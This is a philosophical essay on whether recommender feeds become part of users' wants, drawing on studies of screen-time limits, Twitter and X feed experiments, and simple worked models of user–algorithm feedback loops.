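Brown argues that behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires. He imagines scrolling past one video and then watching another for twelve seconds. The recommender will probably show him more videos like the second, but his behaviour has at least six possible explanations. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The second video may only have caught his eye, and he may have no preference between the two kinds, think the second kind a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both a waste of time and want something else. He may have been "hate-watching", or he may not have been watching at all because his spouse was talking to him.

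The app records the same twelve seconds whatever the user's reason for watching. The economist Amartya Sen similarly criticised inferring preferences from choices in the 1970s. In Brown's illustration, an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown thinks viewing time is even worse evidence of what people want, because a flashy video can hold someone's attention before they have decided anything. He concludes that recommenders built on such signals work against their users' second-order desires "by design".

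A longer record would rule out some of the six explanations. Brown's spouse won't interrupt every video of the same kind, and someone who thinks the videos are a waste of time may eventually delete the app. But if Nora watches until one every night, wishes every morning that she hadn't, and never does anything about it, her history may look exactly like that of a woman who is happy with her evenings, and more history of the same kind won't distinguish them. Brown's argument is therefore strongest for wishes that never affect behaviour.

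### Paying for a limit

People sometimes act on such wishes if they have the means. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and people who reached a limit usually couldn't override it immediately.

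Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent of those with the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Having the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Participants valued three weeks' use of the tool at an average of $4.20.

In a second, independently assigned treatment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The researchers combined both results in an economic model and estimated that 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, is caused by self-control problems, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen in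 advance. This estimate is higher than the 22 minutes that the limits cut because overuse today also builds a habit that increases use tomorrow. It depends on simplifying assumptions about demand and how habits fade.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day to phone use for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were volunteers, the experiment ran early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably made the effect larger. Short videos have also become much more popular since then.

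Brown cites the experiment as evidence that people's use of social media conflicts with their second-order desires. It shows that many people use these apps more than they would have chosen the day before. But the researchers varied how much people used the apps and didn't change the ranking, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem comes from recommenders. People can also set a limit without having a second-order desire. Nora might set one because she wants sleep more than television, without minding that she wants television.

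### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

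Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological timeline, a very small difference compared with how much the ratings varied. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the ranking's selections left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one.

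So engagement ranking matched what people said they wanted only slightly better than showing them whatever was newest, and for politics it did worse. The survey answers may be unreliable, though, since someone who enjoys furious arguments may not like to admit to wanting more of them. In the MovieLens study, members predicted their own ratings better than the algorithms did, which gives some reason to trust what people say about their tastes, but most people have less reason to be embarrassed about the films they like than about enjoying arguments.

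The survey question also doesn't separate first-order from second-order desires. A participant might have answered no because a tweet bored her, or because it held her attention and she wished it hadn't. The audit measures a gap between engagement and stated wishes, which is close to Brown's gap but not the same. Milli and colleagues add that they examined the timelines only once, and that their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

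This gap is a problem for the usual defence of recommenders, that they make people better off by giving them what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the defence fails for recommenders as researchers now conceive them. It requires preferences whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better, and Khosrowi and Beck question whether recommenders have any genuine information about these. They say most research in the field relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined, and they propose an interdisciplinary research programme to give recommenders a sounder basis.

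The defence looks even weaker if recommenders also help produce the preferences they satisfy. Satisfying a preference is a poor argument for having created it, just as quenching customers' thirst is a poor argument for a bar to give them salted peanuts.

### Aims borrowed from other people

Recommenders base much of what they predict about a user on other people's behaviour, a method called collaborative filtering. In *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, King (2019) argues that this method is presumptuous because it assumes that a person will share the aims of people she superficially resembles.

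King illustrates presumption with Celina, a student who has applied for a campus job and could end up selling university merchandise, monitoring a car park or doing clerical work for the philosophy department. In one version, she chooses the sales job herself. In another, her parents choose it for her while she is travelling, because they know she thrives on new experiences. In the third, an administrator assigns it to her because he thinks that most women are too unassertive for the car park and that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention at events. He gives her the job she would have chosen, but his reasoning has almost nothing to do with her as an individual.

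A recommender can likewise correctly predict what Nora will watch without having identified anything she wanted. King explains how with another example. On a sunny Saturday he vaguely wants to do something outdoors. A friend suggests water skiing, and he reads about it, watches a video and gets excited. Half an hour later she suggests a hike instead, and he is disappointed, although he would happily have accepted a hike if she had suggested it first. Suppose she had assumed from the start that he wanted to go water skiing. King would call her assumption over-specific, because he only wanted to do something outdoors, but he wouldn't have objected to it, and it would soon have become true.

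Nora's "something tense" became "Korean thrillers" in much the same way. A row of Danish thrillers might have suited her equally well, but once she had watched the Korean one, the app's prediction looked like a success. King worries that this makes similar people more alike, by turning their vague aims into the same specific ones. The assumption behind the predictions then becomes truer.

Defenders of the joint-constitution view can use King's account, since it describes a want becoming definite during an exchange. But the friend who suggested water skiing also made a vague aim definite, and nobody thinks she became part of his desire to ski. She may have been part of how he worked out what to do that afternoon, and the modest form of the view requires only that.

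### Training the feed

Some users know that the app learns from them and behave accordingly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) by building a music player and analysing how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing about how it learned. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in what they had been told about the algorithm.

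People who had heard about likes pressed "like" or "dislike" for 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Half of all participants had also heard that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to get better recommendations afterwards.

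Cen and colleagues surveyed people about the apps they normally use, and about 47 per cent of participants described adapting their behaviour to influence an algorithm. The figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved punk and wanted more of it. Another leaves the room while unwanted videos play on YouTube, to avoid being "pigeonholed". Others keep several accounts, or worry when a friend with different tastes searches for music on their phone.

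Such behaviour is a problem for any system that treats a like as evidence that the user liked the item. It also complicates Brown's argument, because behaviour can sometimes express a second-order desire, a wish about one's own wants. For example, someone might skip a catchy song because she doesn't want to become the sort of person who listens to it all day. The recommender can't distinguish her skip from ordinary dislike, but it will probably show her fewer such songs, as she wants.

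Cen and colleagues' model fits the external-cause view well, because its strategic user has settled tastes and chooses her behaviour to get better recommendations. But people manage themselves in similar ways, such as by putting the biscuits on a high shelf or leaving the alarm clock across the room. So the fact that a user trains her feed doesn't prove that the feed is outside her mind.

Hiding things from a feed is harder to reconcile with joint constitution. The participant who leaves the room hopes that the algorithm "doesn't know exactly what I want", but if the algorithm is part of that want, it is difficult to see how the want could be hidden from it. The joint-constitution view could still apply to users who cooperate with their feeds. Whether an app was part of what someone wanted would then depend on how honestly she was using it, which might change from one evening to the next.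 We can't tell from the experiment whether training a feed also changes the user's tastes, because the songs didn't depend on what people did.

### Wants that people don't endorse

Otto endorses his notebook automatically, whereas the endorsement Frankfurt describes takes reflection. The difference hardly matters for a notebook of addresses, but someone can endorse a feed automatically and reject it on reflection, as a man does when he watches whatever comes next until midnight and then regrets it. The Blink-182 listener withholds automatic endorsement and questions what the app offers, in order to get a feed they can approve of on reflection.

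If automatic endorsement is the test, the users whose minds extend furthest into their feeds are the most passive ones, including many who would pay for a limit. That is awkward for anyone who sees joint constitution as a partnership, although it doesn't refute the view. The condition that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past is much harder for a viewing history to meet, because the history includes things nobody consciously endorses, such as a twelve-second pause.

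Defenders of joint constitution can reply that ordinary desires often conflict with reflection. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, but the craving is still in his mind. The same goes for the desire that gets Brown's unhappy lawyer to work every day. If a desire can belong to someone who disapproves of it, a user's disapproval of her feed doesn't rule out that the feed is part of her desires.

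This reply succeeds against the objection from endorsement. The Twitter audit and the screen-time experiment both found conflicts between what people do and what they say or plan, but such conflicts are also common within one person's mind. However, Frankfurt describes the unwilling addict as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". If the feed is like a craving, as the defender claims, then it is the part of the user's mind that she is least willing to call her own.

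The reply also doesn't show that the feed plays the role of a craving. The addict craves the drug, whereas the model's score predicts what Nora will do, and the operator decides how to use the prediction. Tobacco companies profit from cravings too, but they can't change what a smoker craves overnight by editing a formula. The comparison works best for habits like opening an app without thinking, where the feed supplies each new prompt. It works badly for a considered preference, which a person can revise by thinking about it, before she does anything an app could record.

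### Feeds that follow instructions

A recommender that followed users' stated wishes would avoid some of these problems. Milli and colleagues simulated one by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. A real platform might do better, because the simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, around half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, but people's stated wishes can still include their prejudices.

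A feed that doesn't rank posts by engagement may still not follow users' wishes. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of three feeds, covering about 20 million posts. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts and favoured constructive discussion. According to Northwestern University, diversifying feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. But the researchers chose the third feed's aims, so for users, one outside party's objective had replaced another's.

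Brown discusses designs that would give users more say. Platforms could survey people about what they want from a feed, or let them choose a filter made by another organisation. More ambitiously, a conversational recommender would let users make requests in ordinary language and refine them over several exchanges. Suppose Nora tells such a system that after ten o'clock she wants nothing longer than an hour. This instruction is much more like an entry in Otto's notebook than her viewing history is, because she wrote it, agreed with it at the time, and could read it again.

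But if Nora already knows what she wants when she gives the instruction, the app only has to carry it out. A recommender that merely obeys therefore passes the endorsement test more easily, but it is less plausibly part of how she works out what she wants. The modest form fits a conversational recommender best when she starts with a vague want and the exchange helps her make it definite.

The strong form might apply to a wish that Nora would otherwise lose. By half past ten she may have stopped caring about her rule, but the app still enforces it, much as the limits in the screen-time experiment enforced what people had decided the day before. If something in her brain held her to the rule, we would call it resolve. On the external-cause view, the app is more like a locked cupboard, which can keep someone to a decision without being part of their will.

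Brown notes that many users see little value in the controls that platforms already offer, though he thinks more ambitious designs might be different. He also sees a risk in giving users too much control. Ellie House would probably never have asked for a "sapphic" playlist, so a recommender that relied on her instructions might never have prompted her to think about her sexuality. Brown suggests that the system could show users which group their behaviour resembles and let them choose whether to see more content of that kind, which would have given House both the suggestion and the chance to refuse it.

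## Whether the contributions of user and algorithm can be separated

Peters's argument that user and algorithm form one system relies partly on Palermos's claim that what passes between them cannot be divided into one side's inputs and the other side's outputs. If Palermos is right, it makes little sense to ask what Nora contributed to her taste for thrillers and what the app contributed. His claim is about how feedback loops work, so we can test it on a loop simple enough to calculate by hand.

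### A loop with exact shares

Let x be Nora's interest in Korean thrillers, from 0 (she wants only baking shows) to 1 (she wants only thrillers). Let a be the app's estimate of x, and suppose the app fills that fraction of her home page with thrillers. At each step, her interest moves a tenth of the way towards what the app shows her, and the estimate moves three tenths of the way towards her interest:

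new x = x + 0.1(a − x)

new a = a + 0.3(x − a)

These rates are invented. Suppose Nora's interest starts at 0.5, with no leaning either way, and the app first estimates it at 0.7, based on people with similar histories. After one step, her interest is 0.52 and the estimate is 0.64. After two, they are 0.532 and 0.604. The gap keeps shrinking, and both settle at 0.55.

Neither Nora's interest nor the app's estimate started at 0.55, but we can calculate how their starting values produced it. Three times Nora's interest plus the app's estimate is 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2 at the start, 1.56 + 0.64 = 2.2 after one step, and 1.596 + 0.604 = 2.2 after two. The total never changes because the estimate always falls by three times as much as her interest rises. Once the two are equal, four times their common value is 2.2, so each is 0.55. For any starting values, the result is three quarters of Nora's starting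 value plus one quarter of the app's.

The app's quarter is the weight of its starting estimate, and it depends on both rates. If the app moved nine tenths of the way towards Nora at each step, its starting estimate would count for only a tenth of the result. If Nora moved as fast as the app does, it would count for half. So the app's share partly reflects how suggestible Nora is, and her share partly reflects how quickly the app learns. The shares measure exactly how much each starting point matters, but they don't measure how much of the result is each party's doing.

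### Two meanings of "input"

The example supports Palermos's point that what a user receives comes partly from the user. The app fills Nora's second page using an estimate of 0.64, which is three tenths of her starting interest plus seven tenths of the app's starting estimate (0.15 + 0.49). With each further step, more of what the app shows her can be traced back to her.

However, "input" can mean something that originates entirely outside a person, or just something that reaches them from outside. Suppose Ben writes to Anna, and she replies with a letter full of his own ideas. Her letter originates partly with him, but it still reaches him from outside. If mixed origins meant the letter wasn't an input, any two people who exchanged letters would become a single system. Nora's loop has inputs and outputs in this second sense at every step, and an engineer could record them separately.

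The example gives Nora and the app separate variables from the start, so it doesn't prove that real users and apps are separate in this way. But Palermos infers inseparability from mutual interaction, and in the example the two sides interact and remain separate. The example moves in steps, while Palermos writes about continuous interaction, but both sides still end at 0.55 if we make the steps as small as we like and keep the ratio of the two rates the same. Real recommenders also take turns with their users, as the app does with Nora.

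Palermos treats continuous mutual interaction as both necessary and sufficient for cognitive extension, and says that it results in non-linear relations. In a linear relation, effects are proportional to their causes, so doubling a push doubles the movement. The loop above is mutual but entirely linear, so Palermos might reply that it is not the kind he means. We should therefore try a non-linear loop.

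### A feed that favours the leading topic

Suppose the app gives extra space to whichever topic is ahead. Instead of a, the fraction of thrillers on the page is now

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

When the app's estimate is 0.5, thrillers still fill half the page, but when it is 0.7, they fill 84 per cent. Nora's interest moves a tenth of the way towards this new share of thrillers, and the app updates its estimate as before.

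| Step | Proportional feed: interest | Proportional feed: estimate | Over-weighted feed: interest | Over-weighted feed: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.532 | 0.604 | 0.557 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.551 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 30 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.830 | 0.793 |
| Eventually | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

At first the estimate falls towards Nora's interest, as it did before. But the feed raises her interest so quickly that the estimate soon reverses, and both climb to 1. If Nora's interest starts at 0.5, any first estimate above 0.5, even 0.51, takes it to 1, and any below 0.5 takes it to 0.

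The result can no longer be divided into fixed shares for Nora and the algorithm. If it could, it would equal a fixed multiple of Nora's starting interest plus a fixed multiple, v, of the first estimate. With her starting interest held constant, raising the first estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the result at 1, so v would have to be 0. But raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 moves the result from 0 to 1, so v would have to be 2.5.

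Nora's starting interest matters too. If the app's first estimate is 0.6, she ends at 1 if she starts at 0.5, but at 0 if she starts at 0.4. Her starting interest can therefore account for the whole difference in outcome, and so can the app's first estimate, so their contributions can't be shares of a single total. A small difference in either one can decide which way her interest moves, but the formula for filling the page, which the operator chose, moves it the rest of the way to 0 or 1.

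Each step still has a distinct input and output. In the first step, the app shows Nora a page that is 84 per cent thrillers, and her interest rises from 0.5 to 0.534. We can state the rule for her response without mentioning the app, because it describes how she would respond to any page, whoever composed it. Palermos is therefore right about this loop if he means that we can't divide up the final result, but not if he means that we can't tell the inputs from the outputs.

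Suppose someone records every page the app shows Nora and plays the recording to Mina, whose interest in thrillers also starts at 0.5 and changes by the same rule. Mina's interest will rise to 0.534, then 0.557, and eventually to 1, as Nora's did, although nothing she does affects the pages. The two cases differ only if something else changes one woman's interest. If a friend puts Mina off thrillers, the recording will still show her the same pages, whereas Nora's app would adjust its pages if the same thing happened to her.

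This case is awkward for the strong form of the joint-constitution view. At every step Nora and Mina are equally interested in thrillers, and it seems natural to say that they want the same thing, even though only Nora is in a loop. A defender could answer that Nora's want includes the app's readiness to adjust, but then two people could feel and act alike all evening and still want different things. The modest form fits the case better, because only Nora is searching with something that responds to her.

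*The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) draws the opposite lesson from a simulation of two simple agents that affect each other through sound. Their interaction has properties that can't be reduced to what each agent contributes alone, and their neural activity has formal properties that neither network could produce in isolation. The paper concludes that the distinction between coupling and constitution, as critics of the extended mind use it, rests on a misunderstanding of non-linear systems. Nora's loop shows a modest version of the same effect, since her interest would stay at 0.5 and the estimate at 0.7 if the two were isolated. But comparing the loop with isolation doesn't show what the loop itself adds, because Mina's interest reaches 1 without a loop when she gets the same input as Nora.

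### Models of changing preferences

Researchers have built much richer models of preference change. These models show what would happen if people's interests followed certain rules, but they don't measure whether real interests do.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues try to separate two effects that people often confuse. They use "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest, and "filter bubble" for the limited selection a recommender shows. To study the echo chamber alone, they consider a system that shows one item repeatedly. This recommender makes no choices, so any change in interest comes from how the user responds.

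In their model, interest in an item is a number with no upper or lower limit, and it "degenerates" if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. They prove that this happens under mild conditions. Roughly, interest degenerates if it always has a chance of rising further when it is above some level, and of falling further when it is below that level. If the steps are also limited in size, and extreme interest becomes more extreme on average by at least some minimum amount at each step, interest eventually goes to positive or negative infinity.

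Their simplest version has no chance in it:

new interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 becomes 1.1, then 1.21, and grows without limit. With k = −0.5 and b = 1, interest settles at 2 wherever it starts, as it might for someone who tires of a thing when she has too much of it. Here k and b describe how the user responds to an item, so they determine whether her interest grows without limit. The recommender affects how fast it grows by determining how often she sees the item. In simulations with 100 items, a system that always picked the items with the fastest-growing effects drove interests to extremes soonest. Picking at random took the longest, but it also eventually drove interests to extremes.

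Jiang and colleagues separate the two sides by holding one still and studying the other. In their division of roles, the user supplies the tendency to run away and the recommender affects its speed, but neither side is given a percentage. The division also depends on where they assume the instability comes from. In the over-weighted example, it comes from the feed. If the app froze its page at 84 per cent thrillers, Nora's interest would settle at 0.84. But a user with a positive k would run away even if the page never changed. A chart of rising interest might look much the same in either case, so someone would have to hold the feed still and watch the user to tell them apart.

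That would be difficult in practice because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, interest is hidden and researchers need a proxy for it. They also assume that items are independent, so that watching one thriller doesn't affect the appetite for another. Nora's case doesn't fit this assumption unless we treat "Korean thrillers" as a single item, which their model allows.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop the independence assumption. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of equal length, in a space whose dimensions might be genres or themes. The user's affinity for an item is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the user's arrow turns towards the item if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it, and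 it turns further when her reaction is stronger. If the system keeps showing her the same item, her preferences converge on it if she initially liked it even slightly, and on its exact opposite if she initially disliked it even slightly.

Dean and Morgenstern also derive a formula for a user's preferences after any number of showings of an item, as a weighted sum of her starting preferences and the item itself. In the version where each showing affects her less than the last, their formula implies that after t showings the item has c × t times the weight of her starting preferences, where c is her initial affinity for it. After five showings, the item has three times the weight if her initial affinity was 0.6, and equal weight if it was 0.2. We can therefore calculate the recommendation's exact share in every case, but that share differs between users because it depends on their initial affinity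 for the item.

A recommender can therefore earn high ratings while learning very little about its users. It only has to find something they mildly like and keep showing it, and they will come to like it more. Dean and Morgenstern think it may be better to leave preferences roughly unchanged. They show that a suitable random mixture of items can do this if the catalogue is rich enough.

Separating the two contributions requires knowing the user's starting preferences, but each recommendation used to measure those preferences also changes them. Even so, Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown vary along every dimension, no other starting preferences close to the true ones would have produced the same ratings. The ratings therefore contain information about the user's preferences before the system influenced her, even though she and the system produced the ratings together. The proof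 assumes exact ratings and a known rule for how preferences change. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimating starting preferences from noisy ratings to later work.

The same is true of the proportional feed. Given 0.532, 0.604 and the two rates, we can run the steps backwards and recover the starting values, 0.5 and 0.7. But once both sides have settled at 0.55, we can't tell from that value alone where they began, because they would also have settled there if Nora had started at 0.6 and the app at 0.4. To separate their contributions, we need a record of how they got there.

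*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a recommender as a contextual bandit, a version of the multi-armed bandit that uses information about users and items. The algorithm treats users' preferences as fixed, but in the model they drift towards whatever it recommends. Because this process is partly random, the paper derives equations for how it behaves on average in the long run.

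Lankireddy and colleagues find that under certain conditions the algorithm learns what users prefer, despite its false assumption. In Nora's case too, the app's final estimate of 0.55 is exactly right, even though the app moved her there from 0.5. An accurate recommender may therefore have found a taste or partly made it, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. Lankireddy and colleagues also find that the long-run result depends heavily on how much the algorithm explores. Algorithms that mostly exploit what has already worked can polarise their users' preferences.

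The algorithm's estimates can also depend partly on its own past choices. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, borrow a model from research on how languages evolve, in which each learner passes on selected data to the next. They calculate that when an algorithm's current estimates determine what data it gets next, what it learns converges on a mixture of its initial assumptions and the bias from its own filtering. For example, if an app shows only items it predicts people will like, their responses can correct its mistakes about those items but not about the ones it left out.

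In the model, what users want doesn't change, yet the algorithm's data still come partly from the user and partly from the algorithm itself. Since this mixing can occur without affecting a user's wants, it is hard to see how it could make the algorithm part of them.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

An experiment might show what is part of what, even if separating inputs from outputs doesn't. Philosophers who study mechanisms use a test that Carl Craver calls mutual manipulability. Something counts as a component of an activity if changing it changes the activity and changing the activity changes it. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at navigating a maze, and having the rat navigate a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. David Kaplan has proposed using the same test to decide where the boundary between cognition and the world lies.

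Clark and Chalmers already relied on something like the first half of this test. Markič's *Extended Cognition* (2017) quotes their remark that if we keep a person's internal structure the same but change the external features, "behavior may change completely".

Nora's app meets both conditions if the activity is her search for something to watch. Her search will change if the operator replaces the row of thrillers with cookery programmes, and the app's estimates and suggestions will change if she starts looking for a film for her niece instead.

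Things that merely affect each other can also pass this test. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road might each adjust their price towards the other's at the rates in the first example. Changing either price would soon change the other. If that were enough for constitution, each station's price would be part of what makes up the other's, which nobody believes.

However, we can change an activity as a whole only by changing one of the things involved or something that acts on them. When Nora starts looking for a children's film, the change reaches the app through her clicks, which is ordinary cause and effect. This matters less in the rat, because Craver's version of the test requires the component to be a part already, and everyone agrees that the hippocampus is part of the rat. People disagree about whether the app is a part. Beate Krickel makes a similar criticism of the test's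 use in this debate, arguing that the test by itself makes it too easy to conclude that cognition extends beyond the body.

The choice of activity also matters, as it did with the man and his dog. Both petrol stations are part of a price war, and the app may well be part of the evening's search, which somewhat supports the modest form. But the strong form requires the app to be part of Nora's want, and the app passes that test only in the way that one station's price passes the test for being part of the other station's price.

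### What the equations leave open

Timing might be a better test. Changing the flour in a loaf immediately changes the loaf, because the flour is part of it, whereas a cause takes time to have its effect. In both versions of Nora's loop, changing the estimate does not affect her interest until the next step, which suggests that the estimate is not part of her interest.

But this follows from how we chose the variables. We let x stand for Nora's interest and gave the app a variable of its own. A defender of the strong form could choose a different quantity to represent what she wants, such as

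W = (3x + a) / 4

In the proportional loop, W starts at 0.55 and stays there while x and a both move towards it. If someone alters the estimate, W changes at once, because the estimate is part of what makes up W. We could describe W as a want that belongs to the pair and that each of them gradually comes to match. We could also describe it as just an average, which is real but isn't anyone's want. Both descriptions have the same equations and give the same predictions about what Nora will watch.

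*Diachronic Constitution* argues that in complex systems whose parts continuously affect one another, constitution takes place over time rather than instantaneously, and can be analysed in terms of causation. If so, Adams and Aizawa's sharp distinction between coupling and constitution doesn't hold for such systems, and Nora and her app may well constitute something over the course of an evening, but so may the petrol stations. To show that what Nora and the app constitute is a want, and that the want is hers, Peters still needs his comparison with the diner, which doesn't depend on the mathematics.

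Mathematics can show that a particular argument from loops fails, or that a question about shares has no answer, but we can't use it to determine which variable in a model represents the want, or whether the model's rules describe real people. In Nora's equations, for example, only the feed changes her interest, so if the app shut down at step 30 of the over-weighted version, her interest would stay at 0.83 forever. Dean and Morgenstern point out that real preferences may also change through internal processes, without any recommendations. Nora's interest might drift back to 0.5 within a week, or she might go on to read Korean crime novels.

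## Whether changed wants outlast the algorithm

On the strong form of the joint-constitution view, the app is part of Nora's want, so the want should disappear or change as soon as the app is gone. A want that the app only caused can remain. The simplest test is to suppose that the streaming service closes after three months, and Nora loses the app, the row of thrillers and her viewing history on the same day. If she looks for Korean films elsewhere that evening, her taste evidently doesn't need the app, but if she picks up a novel and never thinks of thrillers again, perhaps her taste did depend on it.

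### What removal can show

The test is lopsided. If the want survives unchanged after the feed is removed, the feed was not part of it at that point. The feed might have been part of it earlier. Otto could memorise the museum's address before losing his notebook, and Nora's taste could similarly have depended on the app in the first month but not in the third.

Losing a want once the algorithm is gone proves less than keeping it. A power station is not part of a bulb's light, even though the bulb goes dark almost as soon as the current stops. It is a sustaining cause, which has to keep working for its effect to continue. On the external-cause view, the row of thumbnails could sustain Nora's taste in the same way, so even an immediate loss would fit both views. A slow fade would fit the external-cause view better, because habits usually weaken gradually without their prompts. In the screen-time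 experiment, for example, the effect of paying people to use their phones less shrank over several weeks after the payments stopped.

A fair test of whether Nora's taste outlasts the algorithm has to destroy what the app keeps about her, or put it permanently out of reach. Turning off her phone isn't enough. Clark and Chalmers don't require an unbroken link between person and tool, so a defender of the strong form can say that her taste is dormant while the phone is off.

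Persistence doesn't count against the modest form. Someone who does a sum on paper can remember the answer without the paper, and Nora can likewise keep a want that the app helped her work out. To test the modest form by removing the app, we would have to remove it while she was still using it to work out what she wanted, for instance by crashing it at half past nine and seeing whether she could finish her search without it.

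### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The largest experiments on removing a feed algorithm concern politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. Ranking may have little political influence, or, as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out, the algorithm may already have had an effect that switching it off didn't undo.

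Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. At the start, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. Some people therefore switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had and served as comparison groups. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

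The effects in the table are in standard deviations, relative to people who kept their original feed. Affective polarization means feeling warmly towards one's own party and coldly towards the other.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
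| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Chance could explain every figure in the last column. All but the last figure in the middle column are statistically significant, though small. For example, about 25 per cent of those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

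Opinions changed when users gained the algorithm but not when others lost it. This suggests persistence but doesn't establish it, because nobody in the experiment gained the algorithm and then lost it. The people who lost it had used it before the study began, and nobody knows what they thought before they first used it. They may also have differed from the people who had chosen the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't explain the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that unrecorded ones might. For instance, someone who likes to control her own feed might both choose the chronological setting and react more strongly when she loses it.

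If the algorithmic feed had been part of these people's political opinions, seven weeks without it should have changed those opinions relative to those of people who kept it. Switching it off had no effect, so the strong form looks false for opinions of this kind, unless the participants kept something else that the algorithm had given them.

### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the changes in users' wants outlasted the algorithm. People who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. These follows changed even their chronological feeds, which contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept following the same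 accounts, so they presumably kept seeing much of what the algorithm had led them to.

When an operator switches off a feed, a change the feed caused may remain in the person, in the accounts she follows, or in the profile the platform keeps of her. The X experiment doesn't distinguish between the first two. Someone's opinions might have stayed the same because they no longer depended on any feed, or because the accounts she followed kept reinforcing them.

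A list of followed accounts is rather like Otto's notebook, more so than a viewing history, because the user adds each account deliberately and can read the list and delete from it. So if anything on X is part of what a user wants, the list is a better candidate than the ranking algorithm. On the external-cause view, the list works like a magazine subscription, which keeps influencing a reader for years after a friend persuaded her to subscribe.

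The list is also better evidence of preferences for content than the opinion survey is. A person may come to think inflation is the country's most important problem without wanting to read more about it, whereas following an account is a choice about what to read. But people don't always unfollow an account when they lose interest in it. To find out whether users still wanted the activists' posts, researchers would have to remove the follows that the algorithm had prompted and see which accounts people followed again.

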